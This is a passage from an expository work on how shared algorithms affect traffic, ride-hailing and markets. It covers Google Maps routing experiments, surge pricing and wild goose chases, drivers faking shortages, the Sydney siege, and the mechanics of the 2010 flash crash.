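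Google researchers got a more favorable result earlier. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a December day in 2020. They compared drivers' usual routes with the fastest routes, based on traffic data updated every ten minutes. Drivers given the fastest routes saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5 and 3.4 percent.

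The averages cover only the drivers who got the advice, so they do not show whether everyone else became faster or slower. Some drivers in the comparison group may also have been using an app already, which would make the savings look smaller than they were. The number of advised drivers matched the demand for Google's directions at the time, so the simulation did not test full adoption. Traffic was light because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Arora and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned, but the simulations of Rome suggest that this may not hold once many drivers use an app.

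The simulator's peak-hour trip times were also off by about 25 percent when the researchers checked them against real ones. Much of this error probably affects both sides of the comparison, but a saving of a few percent is still hard to measure with such an inaccurate simulator.

The best evidence from real roads comes from an experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities and published in *Nature Cities* in 2026. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments and changed Google Maps to penalize them, so that it preferred other routes with similar travel times. For six months they alternated between days with the change and days with normal routing. Rerouting a random selection of drivers would have been less informative, because the other drivers on the same roads would also have benefited.

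The change affected fewer than 2 percent of the trips that Google observed. Arora and Kreidieh report that median speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2 percent, and fuel use there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all affected segments, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent at peak times. A 0.35 percent increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour drive. Few drivers would notice, but the gain came from changing a small number of routes, and drivers without the app shared in it.

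Google ran the study on its own product. It chose the cities and the segments, and no outsider could repeat the experiment without its cooperation. The company also has an interest in showing that its app can help cities. But the result is partly unfavorable to Google, because it means that the normal routing had been sending some drivers through bottlenecks when equally good routes were available.

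The experiment compared two versions of an app, so it did not test whether the cities would have more or less congestion without routing apps. It did show that an operator can move traffic a little closer to the system optimum without requiring a large sacrifice from any driver. In Braess's example, the optimum would have required most drivers to pass up a much faster route. Google avoided this problem by moving only drivers who had another route of about the same length.

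### Leonia and the Los Angeles fires

Many complaints about routing apps are about traffic leaving the highway and filling side streets, which is the opposite of concentration. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, concluded that app routing spread congestion through the network. This is compatible with the simulations of Italian cities. In typical traffic, the highway is usually fastest, so apps send more cars there. When it jams, an app with live data searches for a way around, which may go through a small town.

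Leonia, New Jersey, is about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York. In January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour, with a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief blamed navigation apps, which reportedly steered thousands of cars a day through the town. But drivers had used Leonia as a detour for decades. Measuring how much traffic the apps added would require counts from before and after drivers began using them.

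*Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) summarizes a CityLab report that the closures calmed traffic, although shops complained of losing customers. According to the town's attorney, quoted by News 12 New Jersey, the town never enforced the ban. If both accounts are right, road signs and changes to the apps' maps were enough to keep many drivers away. That fits the police chief's explanation, but signs threatening a $200 fine could also have deterred drivers who had no app.

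A commuter sued, and the state's transportation department joined the case. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) threw out the rules that August because they affected a state road and Leonia had not asked for the state's approval. He did not need to decide whether apps had caused the traffic. According to CBS News, the court also ordered Leonia to tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open. Leonia passed revised rules in September, but the state's transportation commissioner rejected some of the town's ordinances in 2020, according to a later opinion from the New Jersey Appellate Division.

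Routing apps may also have sent drivers into danger during the wildfires around Los Angeles in December 2017. Apps favor streets with little traffic, and streets in an evacuated neighborhood are quiet because everyone has fled. A USA Today report in the AI Incident Database (2017) describes users' warnings that apps had directed them to such neighborhoods. Another report in the database describes a motion by Paul Koretz, a city councilman, who said that phones had sent drivers into the fire zone on unfamiliar streets.

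The local radio station KPCC reported as fact that navigation apps had sent drivers into the Skirball Fire zone, in *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). But in Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police spokesperson said that the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire, and that its warning was a precaution. In CNET's *California wildfires* (2017), another officer softened the advice, telling drivers to use the apps with caution near the fires. Several people complained on social media that apps had not registered the closure of the 405 freeway. These posts make it likely that some drivers got bad directions, but they do not show how many, or that anyone was harmed.

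Waze did close roads in its app, but it relied on other people to report closures. At one point it had closed 110 road segments, only 13 of which the city's transportation department had identified. Soon afterward the number reached about 150, according to Carrier Management (2017), but the fires were moving so fast that the company had trouble keeping up. London's ambulance computer had made a similar error in reverse when it listed free ambulances as busy. Los Angeles at least had a separate check, because police officers at key junctions could turn drivers back whatever their phones recommended.

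### When a shared router helps and when it harms

A routing app can spread traffic only if the city has other good roads. *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) scored trips in 56 cities on a scale from 0 to 10. Trips scored high if they had many routes that were nearly as fast as the best one and overlapped little. About 12 percent of the trips near the bottom of the scale were severely congested, compared with 2 percent near the top. In ordinary traffic, the score made no difference. Tokyo had the highest score and Mumbai the lowest, so the same app has much more room to help in Tokyo than in Mumbai.

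The effect also depends on the share of drivers who follow the advice. When few do, they can use roads that other drivers have left underused, and both the Salt Lake City and the Italian simulations found savings in this case. In heavy traffic, the savings may shrink or disappear once most drivers follow similar advice, and they can turn into losses, as in Rome. The adoption rate at which this happens differs between cities and apps.

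The operator can raise that limit by considering how each recommendation affects other drivers. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modeled a central router that gave varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant time savings. Google's experiment is consistent with this finding. Operators could also randomize their advice when drivers have equally good options.

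None of this protects drivers from missing or outdated information. More users usually give an app better data about ordinary jams, but once a street has been evacuated, no users are left there to report a fire. A shared router then does the most harm when everyone follows it. Drivers who see smoke can still turn around, and some will ignore the app from the start, as many players in the two-road game ignored the road that looked faster. A company that replaces those drivers with cars that all follow the same router removes this protection and needs another way to find out when the map is wrong.

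## Does surge pricing cause spirals or prevent them?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft do not own most of their cars, and their drivers can turn down trips or go home. To match cars to passengers, the companies rely heavily on surge pricing, which raises fares automatically. Surge pricing can stop a spiral in which a busy fleet carries fewer and fewer people, but it also gives drivers a reason to create shortages on purpose. The evidence for the first effect is stronger.

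Uber, Lyft and China's Didi handled more than 28 billion rides and deliveries in 2024, according to Hall's *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026).

### From the radio to the app

Regulators often set taxi fares, so a dispatcher who ran short of cars on a rainy Friday night could not raise the price, and callers either waited or gave up.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) describes how Uber worked in Houston in spring 2017. A rider entered a destination and saw a fare and a pickup time. If the rider accepted, the app offered the trip to the nearest available driver, who had a few seconds to take it before the offer went to the next nearest. Uber set surge prices separately for hexagonal areas about 400 meters across and could change them every two minutes.

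Waiting drivers see these prices on a map. A label of "1.6x" meant that trips from that area paid 60 percent more than usual. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018), a study posted by Uber, found that seeing the map explained 10 to 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. A higher fare affects riders sooner than it adds drivers, because some riders immediately decide to wait or take the bus, while drivers need several minutes to arrive.

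Early comparisons with taxis favored the apps. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) found that drivers for UberX, Uber's main service, had a passenger in the car for about half their working time, a share on average 30 percent higher than for taxi drivers. The advantage was over 40 percent in Boston and San Francisco but almost zero in New York, where crowded streets make it easy to hail a cab.

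Surge pricing was only one of four likely reasons for the difference, along with better matching, a larger fleet and the rules that stop taxis from picking up passengers outside their home city. Cramer and Krueger could not separate these effects. The taxi figures were from 2013, mostly before Uber had taken many customers, which probably made taxis look better than they would have a year or two later. Uber supplied its own figures and had earlier commissioned a paper that Krueger co-wrote.

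### The wild goose chase

Sending the nearest free car works well when many cars are free. When few are, the nearest one may be across town, and its driver spends a long time reaching the passenger. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) showed how this can make a whole market break down. Knoepfle worked at Uber, which provided the data.

Every working driver is either idle, on the way to a passenger or carrying one. Suppose that L drivers are working, I of them are idle, and the fleet completes Q trips a minute. If the average ride takes t minutes, tQ drivers are carrying passengers at any moment. If the average pickup takes T minutes, another TQ are on their way to one. Together these make up the fleet:

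L = I + tQ + TQ

Pickup time depends on the number of idle cars, so it is written T(I). Solving for the number of trips gives:

Q = (L − I) / (t + T(I))

More idle cars shorten pickup times but leave fewer cars to carry passengers. If cars are spread evenly over a city and drive in straight lines, pickup time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of idle cars, so four times as many idle cars halve the pickup time. The table shows a fleet of 100 drivers with 15-minute rides and a pickup time of 30/√I minutes, where I is the number of idle cars.

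| Idle cars | Pickup time (minutes) | Cars on the way to a passenger | Cars carrying a passenger | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 66 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 28 | 56 | 3.7 |
| 36 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 3.2 |

The fleet can complete 3.2 trips a minute with either 4 or 36 idle cars, but passengers wait 15 minutes when 4 are idle and 5 minutes when 36 are. It can complete the most trips, about 3.7 a minute, with around 15 idle cars. With fewer idle cars, the fleet is in what Castillo and colleagues call a wild goose chase, where all the drivers are busy but many are driving empty cars across the city.

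Suppose passengers normally request 3.5 trips a minute, which the fleet can handle comfortably with about 27 idle cars. Then a concert ends, and the extra requests leave only 4 cars idle. Service keeps getting worse even after requests return to 3.5 a minute. The fleet is now completing only 3.2 trips a minute, so new requests use up idle cars faster than finished trips replace them. Each new pickup is then farther away and ties up a car for longer, which leaves even fewer cars idle.

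Drivers' and passengers' reactions can make the problem worse. Drivers who spend most of an hour on unpaid pickups earn less, and some go home, which shrinks the fleet. Passengers facing a long wait cancel, sometimes after a driver has set off. Long waits eventually discourage enough people that requests match what the fleet can handle, but by then the fleet may be serving far fewer passengers than before the rush.

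A higher fare can reverse this spiral. If it cuts requests from 3.5 a minute to 3.0, cars start to become free faster than new requests take them. Once more than about 7 cars are idle, the fleet can again handle 3.5 requests a minute, and the fare can come down. Turning away one request in seven for a while lets the fleet carry more people afterward, even if the higher fare attracts no extra drivers. These numbers assume that the fleet has time to settle at each level of idle cars. It would not have time in a real rush, but the change would be in the same direction.

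The spiral comes from always sending a car at once, however far away it is, so a human dispatcher who followed that rule could start one too. Castillo and colleagues suggest that telephone taxis avoided the spiral because their slow service deterred all but a few groups of customers, such as people going to the airport. Street hailing avoids it because the taxi is already there when the passenger hails it. Ambulance services have the same problem as Uber, because a distant ambulance is tied up for longer, but they cannot raise prices to discourage callers.

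A ride-hailing company can also refuse to send cars beyond a certain distance, or make passengers queue, as Didi did when it gave up surge pricing. Passengers then don't know how long they will wait for a match, and product managers at Uber were reluctant to lose the moment when a rider sees a car already on its way. The published version of the study, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, concludes that some changes to the matching rule would also prevent wild goose chases, but that surge pricing works better.

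### What happened in Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues looked for wild goose chases in Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They grouped half-hour periods by the number of drivers working. In the three groups with the fewest drivers, completed trips rose with pickup time up to about five minutes and then fell, as the formula predicts. In the groups with the most drivers, completed trips leveled off at long pickup times but did not clearly fall.

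They also calculated what they call slack, the number of idle cars divided by the number on their way to a passenger. In the 100-car example, the trouble starts when slack falls below one half. In a real city the threshold lies between a quarter and a half, depending on the streets and the size of the fleet. Slack in Manhattan was below one half in 11.4 percent of the half-hours and below a quarter in 1.4 percent. As slack fell toward one half, service deteriorated abruptly, with more passengers canceling and more people opening the app to find no car nearby.

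Some of this would have happened anyway, since fewer idle cars always mean longer pickups. But service got sharply worse near the level the theory had predicted, which is stronger evidence. Surge pricing was in use throughout, so the records contain brief episodes that Uber's system failed to prevent. They don't show how bad a rush would have been without surge pricing. Surge prices rose steeply only when slack fell below about 0.3, and the researchers thought Uber might do better to react sooner.

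In a model fitted to the Manhattan data, a fare 30 percent above the best one reduced total welfare (the combined benefit to passengers, drivers and the company) by less than 4 percent, while a fare 30 percent below it reduced welfare by 41 percent. A company that had to charge the same fare all week would therefore do best to set it high, at about the level that surge pricing would exceed in only 8 percent of hours. On this estimate, a ban on surge pricing would make most rides more expensive.

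### Shortages that drivers create

Surge pricing raises fares when cars are scarce, so drivers can profit by making cars look scarce. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes an ABC News report about Reagan National Airport near Washington. Several times a night, Uber and Lyft drivers there switched off their apps together for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage, though anyone at the airport could have seen that the cars were still there. It raised the fare, and the drivers switched back on to collect it.

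In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) explained the drivers' reasoning with a game in which two drivers compete for an average of between one and two customers. Each driver can leave the app on or switch it off briefly. If only one switches off, the fare rises, but the driver who stays on is sure of a customer and the other gets only the remaining demand. If both switch off, the fare rises further and they share the customers equally when they return.

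The table shows what each driver can expect to earn in this game, with a normal fare of $10 and a surge of up to $10 more.

| | Average of 1.5 customers | Average of 1.8 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay on | $7.50 each | $9.00 each |
| Only one switches off | $6.67 for that driver, $13.33 for the other | $11.56 for that driver, $14.44 for the other |
| Both switch off | $15.00 each | $18.00 each |

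With 1.5 customers, a driver who switches off alone loses money, so switching off works only if each driver trusts the other to do the same. With 1.8, switching off pays better whatever the other driver does. These results assume that passengers accept any fare and that drivers can return before the fare drops. If higher fares put passengers off, switching off is riskier and pays off in fewer situations.

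Schröder and colleagues then looked for the pattern in real prices. On May 31 and in June 2019, they recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. They separated slow changes, which usually reflect traffic, from the sudden jumps of a surge. At Reagan National, fares jumped repeatedly late in the evening, with no apparent relation to the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Several other locations had similar jumps, including some in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

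The researchers could not see how many drivers were online anywhere. They acknowledged that prices alone did not prove that drivers had caused the surges, but considered it likely because the incentive exists everywhere. The pricing system itself could also be the cause. Yu and colleagues mention work by Freund and van Ryzin in which a system that could only switch between a high and a low fare produced cycles without any plotting by drivers. The case for deliberate shortages is good at Reagan National, where reporters described what the drivers were doing, but much weaker in cities where the only evidence is the pattern of prices.

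It is also unclear whether drivers gain from going offline together. In the mathematical model of Yu and colleagues, this can be a stable strategy, meaning that no driver does better by abandoning it alone. But when there are enough cars and riders, drivers as a group earn less than they would at a steady fare. A few get the high fare, many get a low one as the price falls back, and everyone waits longer. Passengers who get a ride may pay less on average, but service becomes unreliable.

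The two studies point to remedies other than a cap on surges, the remedy politicians usually propose. Schröder and colleagues concluded that a cap would not prevent deliberate shortages and might encourage them in some markets. Yu and colleagues recommended a minimum fare instead, because drivers go offline when fares drop too low to be worth accepting.

Drivers can also exploit a surge individually, by refusing trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) showed why multiplying the fare encouraged this. At 1.6 times the normal rate, a $10 trip pays $6 extra and a $50 trip pays $30 extra, so drivers can earn more by turning down short trips and waiting for a long one. Each refusal delays a passenger and passes the worse job to another driver. Uber, where Nazerzadeh also worked, changed the rule so that the surge adds a nearly fixed amount to drivers' pay for each trip. This removes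 much of the reason to refuse short trips without forcing anyone to accept them.

### Who gained and who lost

Castillo (2025), in the published version of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's records to build a model of Houston, then simulated the city with fares that depended only on distance and time. For every $100 that riders spent, surge pricing created $2.15 more benefit overall than those fares did. Riders gained $3.57, while drivers lost 98 cents and Uber lost 50 cents of current profit. Riders at every income level benefited. Drivers who worked long hours, especially women, lost the most.

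In a 2020 draft with somewhat different figures, Castillo explains the pattern. Surge pricing shortens waits for both sides, but a rider with a flight to catch values saving ten minutes more than a driver earning little more than the minimum wage does. It also gives scarce rides to the people willing to pay most for them, which doesn't benefit drivers. Finally, it lets Uber keep the average fare lower, which benefits riders at drivers' expense, because the company no longer needs a high fare all day to avoid wild goose chases.

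Uber apparently accepted lower profits. Castillo thought this plausible if satisfied riders were worth more to Uber in the long run. He could not say what would happen where companies compete, since Uber was the only ride-hailing company in Houston at the time. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because part of Uber's data is confidential. The journal published artificial data in its place and tested a simplified version of the code.

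A study of two Chinese cities found a similar split among drivers. Tang, who co-wrote the study, reports in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* that after surge pricing was introduced, full-time drivers earned 7.8 percent less a week and part-time drivers earned 21.3 percent more. The part-timers worked 17 percent more hours, so much of their gain came from extra work. New drivers also took some of the trips that full-timers would otherwise have had.

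Both studies compare surge pricing with a fixed fare on the same kind of app, so neither shows whether drivers or passengers were better off with these apps than with radio dispatch.

### The Sydney siege

On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's business district. People hurried to leave the area, and Uber's fares rose to four times the normal level, CNN (2014) reported that day. According to KQED, the minimum fare was briefly 100 Australian dollars, and the app displayed "Demand is off the charts!"

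The pricing rule worked as designed. It raised fares because requests exceeded available cars, as it would have done after a football match, and it had no information about why people wanted to leave. The higher fares also gave drivers an incentive to head toward a siege and made leaving more expensive for people who had little choice about it.

Uber's staff knew what was happening but let the surge continue, and a spokesperson at first defended it as a way to bring in more drivers. After an outcry on social media, the company made rides out of the district free and refunded the higher fares. Eight days later, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf in *An Apology* that failing to stop the surge immediately had been "the wrong decision".

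Switching off surge pricing in an emergency does not solve the shortage of drivers. Free rides attract more requests, which is how a wild goose chase begins, and drivers still need a reason to come. The company can charge passengers little or nothing and pay drivers extra itself, which is expensive, but emergencies are rare.

Governments have since tried to arrange the override in advance. Uber had already agreed with US regulators to cap surges during national emergencies, according to NDTV (2014). Years later, after a train breakdown stranded passengers in Sydney, the state government and Uber agreed to limit surges during serious disruptions. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* says some surge will remain, to attract drivers. The agreement also gives Uber's security center a direct contact in the state's transport control room, so that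 people who can change the fares hear when the trains have stopped.

### Fares and pay since 2023

Most of this research describes a system in which drivers received a roughly fixed share of the fare, so a surge that raised the fare by half also raised the driver's pay by about half. Uber has since separated driver pay from the fare in several markets.

In Britain, Uber used to keep 20 percent of each fare, and later 25 percent. Early in 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the time, the place, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors Uber has not disclosed. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the results using records of 1.5 million trips, which 258 British drivers obtained under data-protection law.

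After the change, drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 to £19.06. Uber's average share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it took half. Passengers paid more, while drivers waited longer between jobs and could no longer predict their pay from similar past trips. Most drivers earned less per hour, though a small number earned more.

The drivers were volunteers recruited through an organization that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not be typical. The study also compares pay before and after 2023 without a control group of drivers who stayed on the old system, so other changes, such as more drivers competing for work, could explain part of the fall in pay. Uber rejected the findings (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). Since December 2024, Uber has told drivers its average share for each week, but not its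 share of each trip.

American drivers have protested too. *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, from the San Francisco Public Press, cites experts who say the apps use a driver's record to work out the lowest pay that person will accept. Uber disputes this and says drivers are free to refuse any offer. But its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the company could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based partly on their behavior.

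Passengers may also get individual prices. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft quoted customers very different fares for the same rides, even when they ordered at the same time (Viviani, *Same rides, different prices*, 2026). These differences do not show whether the companies used personal data to set fares. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Uber, Lyft and seven other companies to explain how they set prices and, where relevant, workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the agency is asking whether pay offers depend on things like a driver's phone use or history of accepting trips. The inquiry is a study, and the FTC has not accused the companies of breaking the law.

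Individual offers could make deliberate shortages harder to organize, because drivers at an airport can no longer all wait for the same number to appear on a map. They also make such shortages harder to detect, since Schröder and colleagues' method relies on one recorded fare representing what everyone is charged. Separating pay from fares also weakens the argument that surge pricing brings more cars. A high fare still discourages passengers, but it attracts drivers only if the company passes enough of it on to them.

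## What did automated market-making do in the 2010 flash crash?

Uber sets its own fares, but share prices come from the offers of thousands of buyers and sellers. Trading programs now make many of those offers. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its low, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

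### Order books and the traders who fill them

An exchange keeps the standing offers for each stock in an order book. Suppose the book for one stock holds offers to buy 300 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.99 and 1,000 at $19.98. Someone who sells 600 shares at once gets $20.00 for the first 300 and $19.99 for the rest, so the sale hardly moves the price. This stock has good liquidity, meaning people can buy or sell a lot of it quickly without moving the price far. But the buyers can cancel their offers at any time, and if they all do, the same sale goes to the next-highest offer left in the book, however low it is.

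Market-makers supply many of these offers. A market-maker who buys at $19.99 and sells at $20.01 earns two cents a share, provided the price does not drop in between. To limit that risk, market-makers hold small amounts for short periods and try to sell quickly when they have bought too much.

Much of the trading in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had already moved elsewhere by the time the exchange phased out its specialists, who had a duty to keep the market orderly. A few months before the crash, the SEC described the move from specialists on one floor to automated trading across many venues (Federal Register, 2010). The exchange's portion of trading in its own listed shares fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009.

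The new market-makers were mostly firms trading for themselves. Some still had a formal duty to quote prices for shares, but nobody had such a duty in the market where the flash crash began.

### A sale with no limit on price

That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, wrote with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and released that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its narrative at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and add their analysis of daytime E-mini trading on May 6 and the three days before.

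Markets were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

At first, high-frequency traders were among those who absorbed the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues use this term for the 16 busiest of the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. On the preceding days, these 16 had taken part in about a third of all trading. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, worth roughly $220 million, so a 1 percent fall at that peak would have cost them over $2 million. Slower market-makers never held more than 1,500 contracts.

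Together these traders could take on only a small fraction of the 75,000 contracts. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. By 2:45:28 p.m. the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

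The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, which is often true. But volume counts every trade, including repeated trades of the same contract between traders who don't want to keep it. According to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the pause described below, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The report called this a "hot potato" effect. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, says that the extra volume made the 9 percent program sell faster, which probably increased its effect on the price.

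A simplified example shows how strong this feedback loop can be. Suppose all other trading comes to 6,000 contracts a minute, about the average for the three previous days. Each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts a minute, total volume is 6,000 + *ns*. The program's pace settles when its sales equal 9 percent of that:

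s = 0.09 × (6,000 + ns), which gives s = 540 / (1 − 0.09n)

| Times each contract changes hands | Contracts sold per minute | Total volume per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | 6,593 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 4 | 844 | 9,375 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 1,929 | 21,429 | 39 minutes |
| 10 | 5,400 | 60,000 | 14 minutes |
| 12 | Never settles | Keeps growing | – |

In the last row, every contract sold adds 12 to the volume, and 9 percent of 12 is more than one. Each sale therefore leads to more than one further sale in the next minute, and the pace rises until the program runs out of contracts or buyers. When each sale leads to less than one further sale, the pace levels off, but that level rises steeply with the number of times each contract changes hands. Going from eight changes of hands to ten almost triples it.

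The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. In the example, selling at that rate would require each contract to change hands about nine times. The real number was probably lower, because trading was also heavier that day for other reasons.

The same company had made a similar sale before. According to the staff report, it combined manual trading with several programs that considered price and time as well as volume on that occasion, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The market was calmer then, so comparing the two sales does not isolate the effect of human involvement. Still, either a cap on contracts sold per minute or a minimum price would have stopped the loop in the flash crash.

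### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It halted trading if the next trades would have moved the price more than six index points, to prevent a chain of "stop" orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning.

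Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program still had some 40,000 contracts left and, according to the staff report, kept selling them until about 2:51 while the price was going up. So the amount of selling cannot by itself explain the crash. The number of buyers in the order book at the time mattered just as much, and the pause gave buyers time to come back without trading against a price that changed many times a second.

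Five seconds is a long time for trading programs and probably long enough for some of the people watching them to act, though it is too short for a committee to make a decision or even for a phone call.

### From futures to shares

By then, the selling on May 6 had spread from futures to the stock market through traders who profit from price gaps between the two. Their trades normally keep prices consistent. When the E-mini fell below the value of the shares it represents, these traders bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold a fund that holds all of them.

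Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, since a sudden jump often means the data is wrong. NASDAQ's automated systems had done much the same in 1987. Each firm had good reason to stop and check, but when many stopped within minutes of each other, the buy orders for individual shares disappeared.

Only placeholder quotes, known as stub quotes, remained in some order books. Exchange rules required certain market-makers to offer both to buy and to sell at all times, but did not require sensible prices. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to lead to trades, but when there was no other buyer for ordinary investors' automatic sell orders, the exchanges' computers matched them with the stub quotes.

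Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40, including some sales at a penny. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a sale at 59 percent below the earlier price still stood. Cancellation also gives traders a reason to stay away during the next crash, when the market most needs buyers, because anyone who buys and quickly resells may lose the purchase and still owe the shares.

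### The dispute over blame

The staff report began its account with the mutual fund company's program, but Bart Chilton, a member of the CFTC, saw "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) mentioned bad economic news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the big sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced by the official account. The program's 75,000 contracts were less than 2 percent of trading on May 6, when volume was more than double the recent average of 2.4 million contracts a day. But no trader had changed its position by that much in one day since the start of the year, and the program did it in about 20 minutes.

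High-frequency traders were also suspected of contributing to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently as prices fell by comparing second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price. They found no significant change in this relationship from the three days before. The relationship did change for the slower market-makers, and the staff report also found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

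The high-frequency traders played a part in the crash because their usual trading was quite aggressive. On the days before it, they accounted for 34 percent of the contracts sold into standing buy orders at the best price. Their share rose to 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped a step, and fell to 15 percent right after the drop. They were good at sensing that a price was about to move and taking the last orders at the old price. In a calm market, other buyers replace those orders immediately. On May 6 there were few other buyers, so the same habit, harmless or mildly annoying on other days, probably did more damage.

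The finding has limits. The researchers saw completed trades, not orders, so a trader who cancelled all its offers would appear in their data only as trading less. High-frequency traders' share of volume did fall that day, from 34 to 29 percent. The fall in prices lasted less than 14 minutes, which gives a statistical test little data, and "no significant change" does not prove that nothing changed. The study is also not independent of the official report, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC and the staff report relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

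Another explanation is fragmentation, the splitting of trading among venues. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarize, argue that the link between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. If so, buyers in one market could not absorb selling in the other. Madhavan found that the funds whose prices fell as far as placeholder quotes had highly fragmented trading. Fragmentation helps explain why some shares fell to a penny while the E-mini, which traded in one place, lost only a few percent, but it is less clear that fragmentation started the fall.

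Five years later, US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the crash. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London and used a program for spoofing, or placing orders and cancelling them before they can be filled. On May 6 his false sell orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the book. Other traders' programs used the order book to predict prices, so the false orders misled all of them in the same way. Drivers at Reagan National Airport similarly misled Uber by switching off their apps to fake a shortage.

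Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He may have made a fragile market worse, but it seems unlikely that he caused the crash alone. He switched off the program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing unusual happened.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the big sale, the small holdings of fast traders, the false orders and the scattered share trading could all have contributed. Nobody can rerun the afternoon of May 6, 2010 without one of them to see how much it mattered.

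### People under the same strain in 1987

The crash of October 1987 is the obvious comparison, because people still made most of the trading decisions. Some of them, though, followed formulas for portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling as prices fell. In one version, a fund worth $100 million that must not drop below $90 million has a cushion of $10 million, and keeps five times the cushion, $50 million, in shares. If shares lose 10 percent, the fund is worth $95 million and the cushion shrinks to $5 million. The formula now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund must sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million into a falling market.

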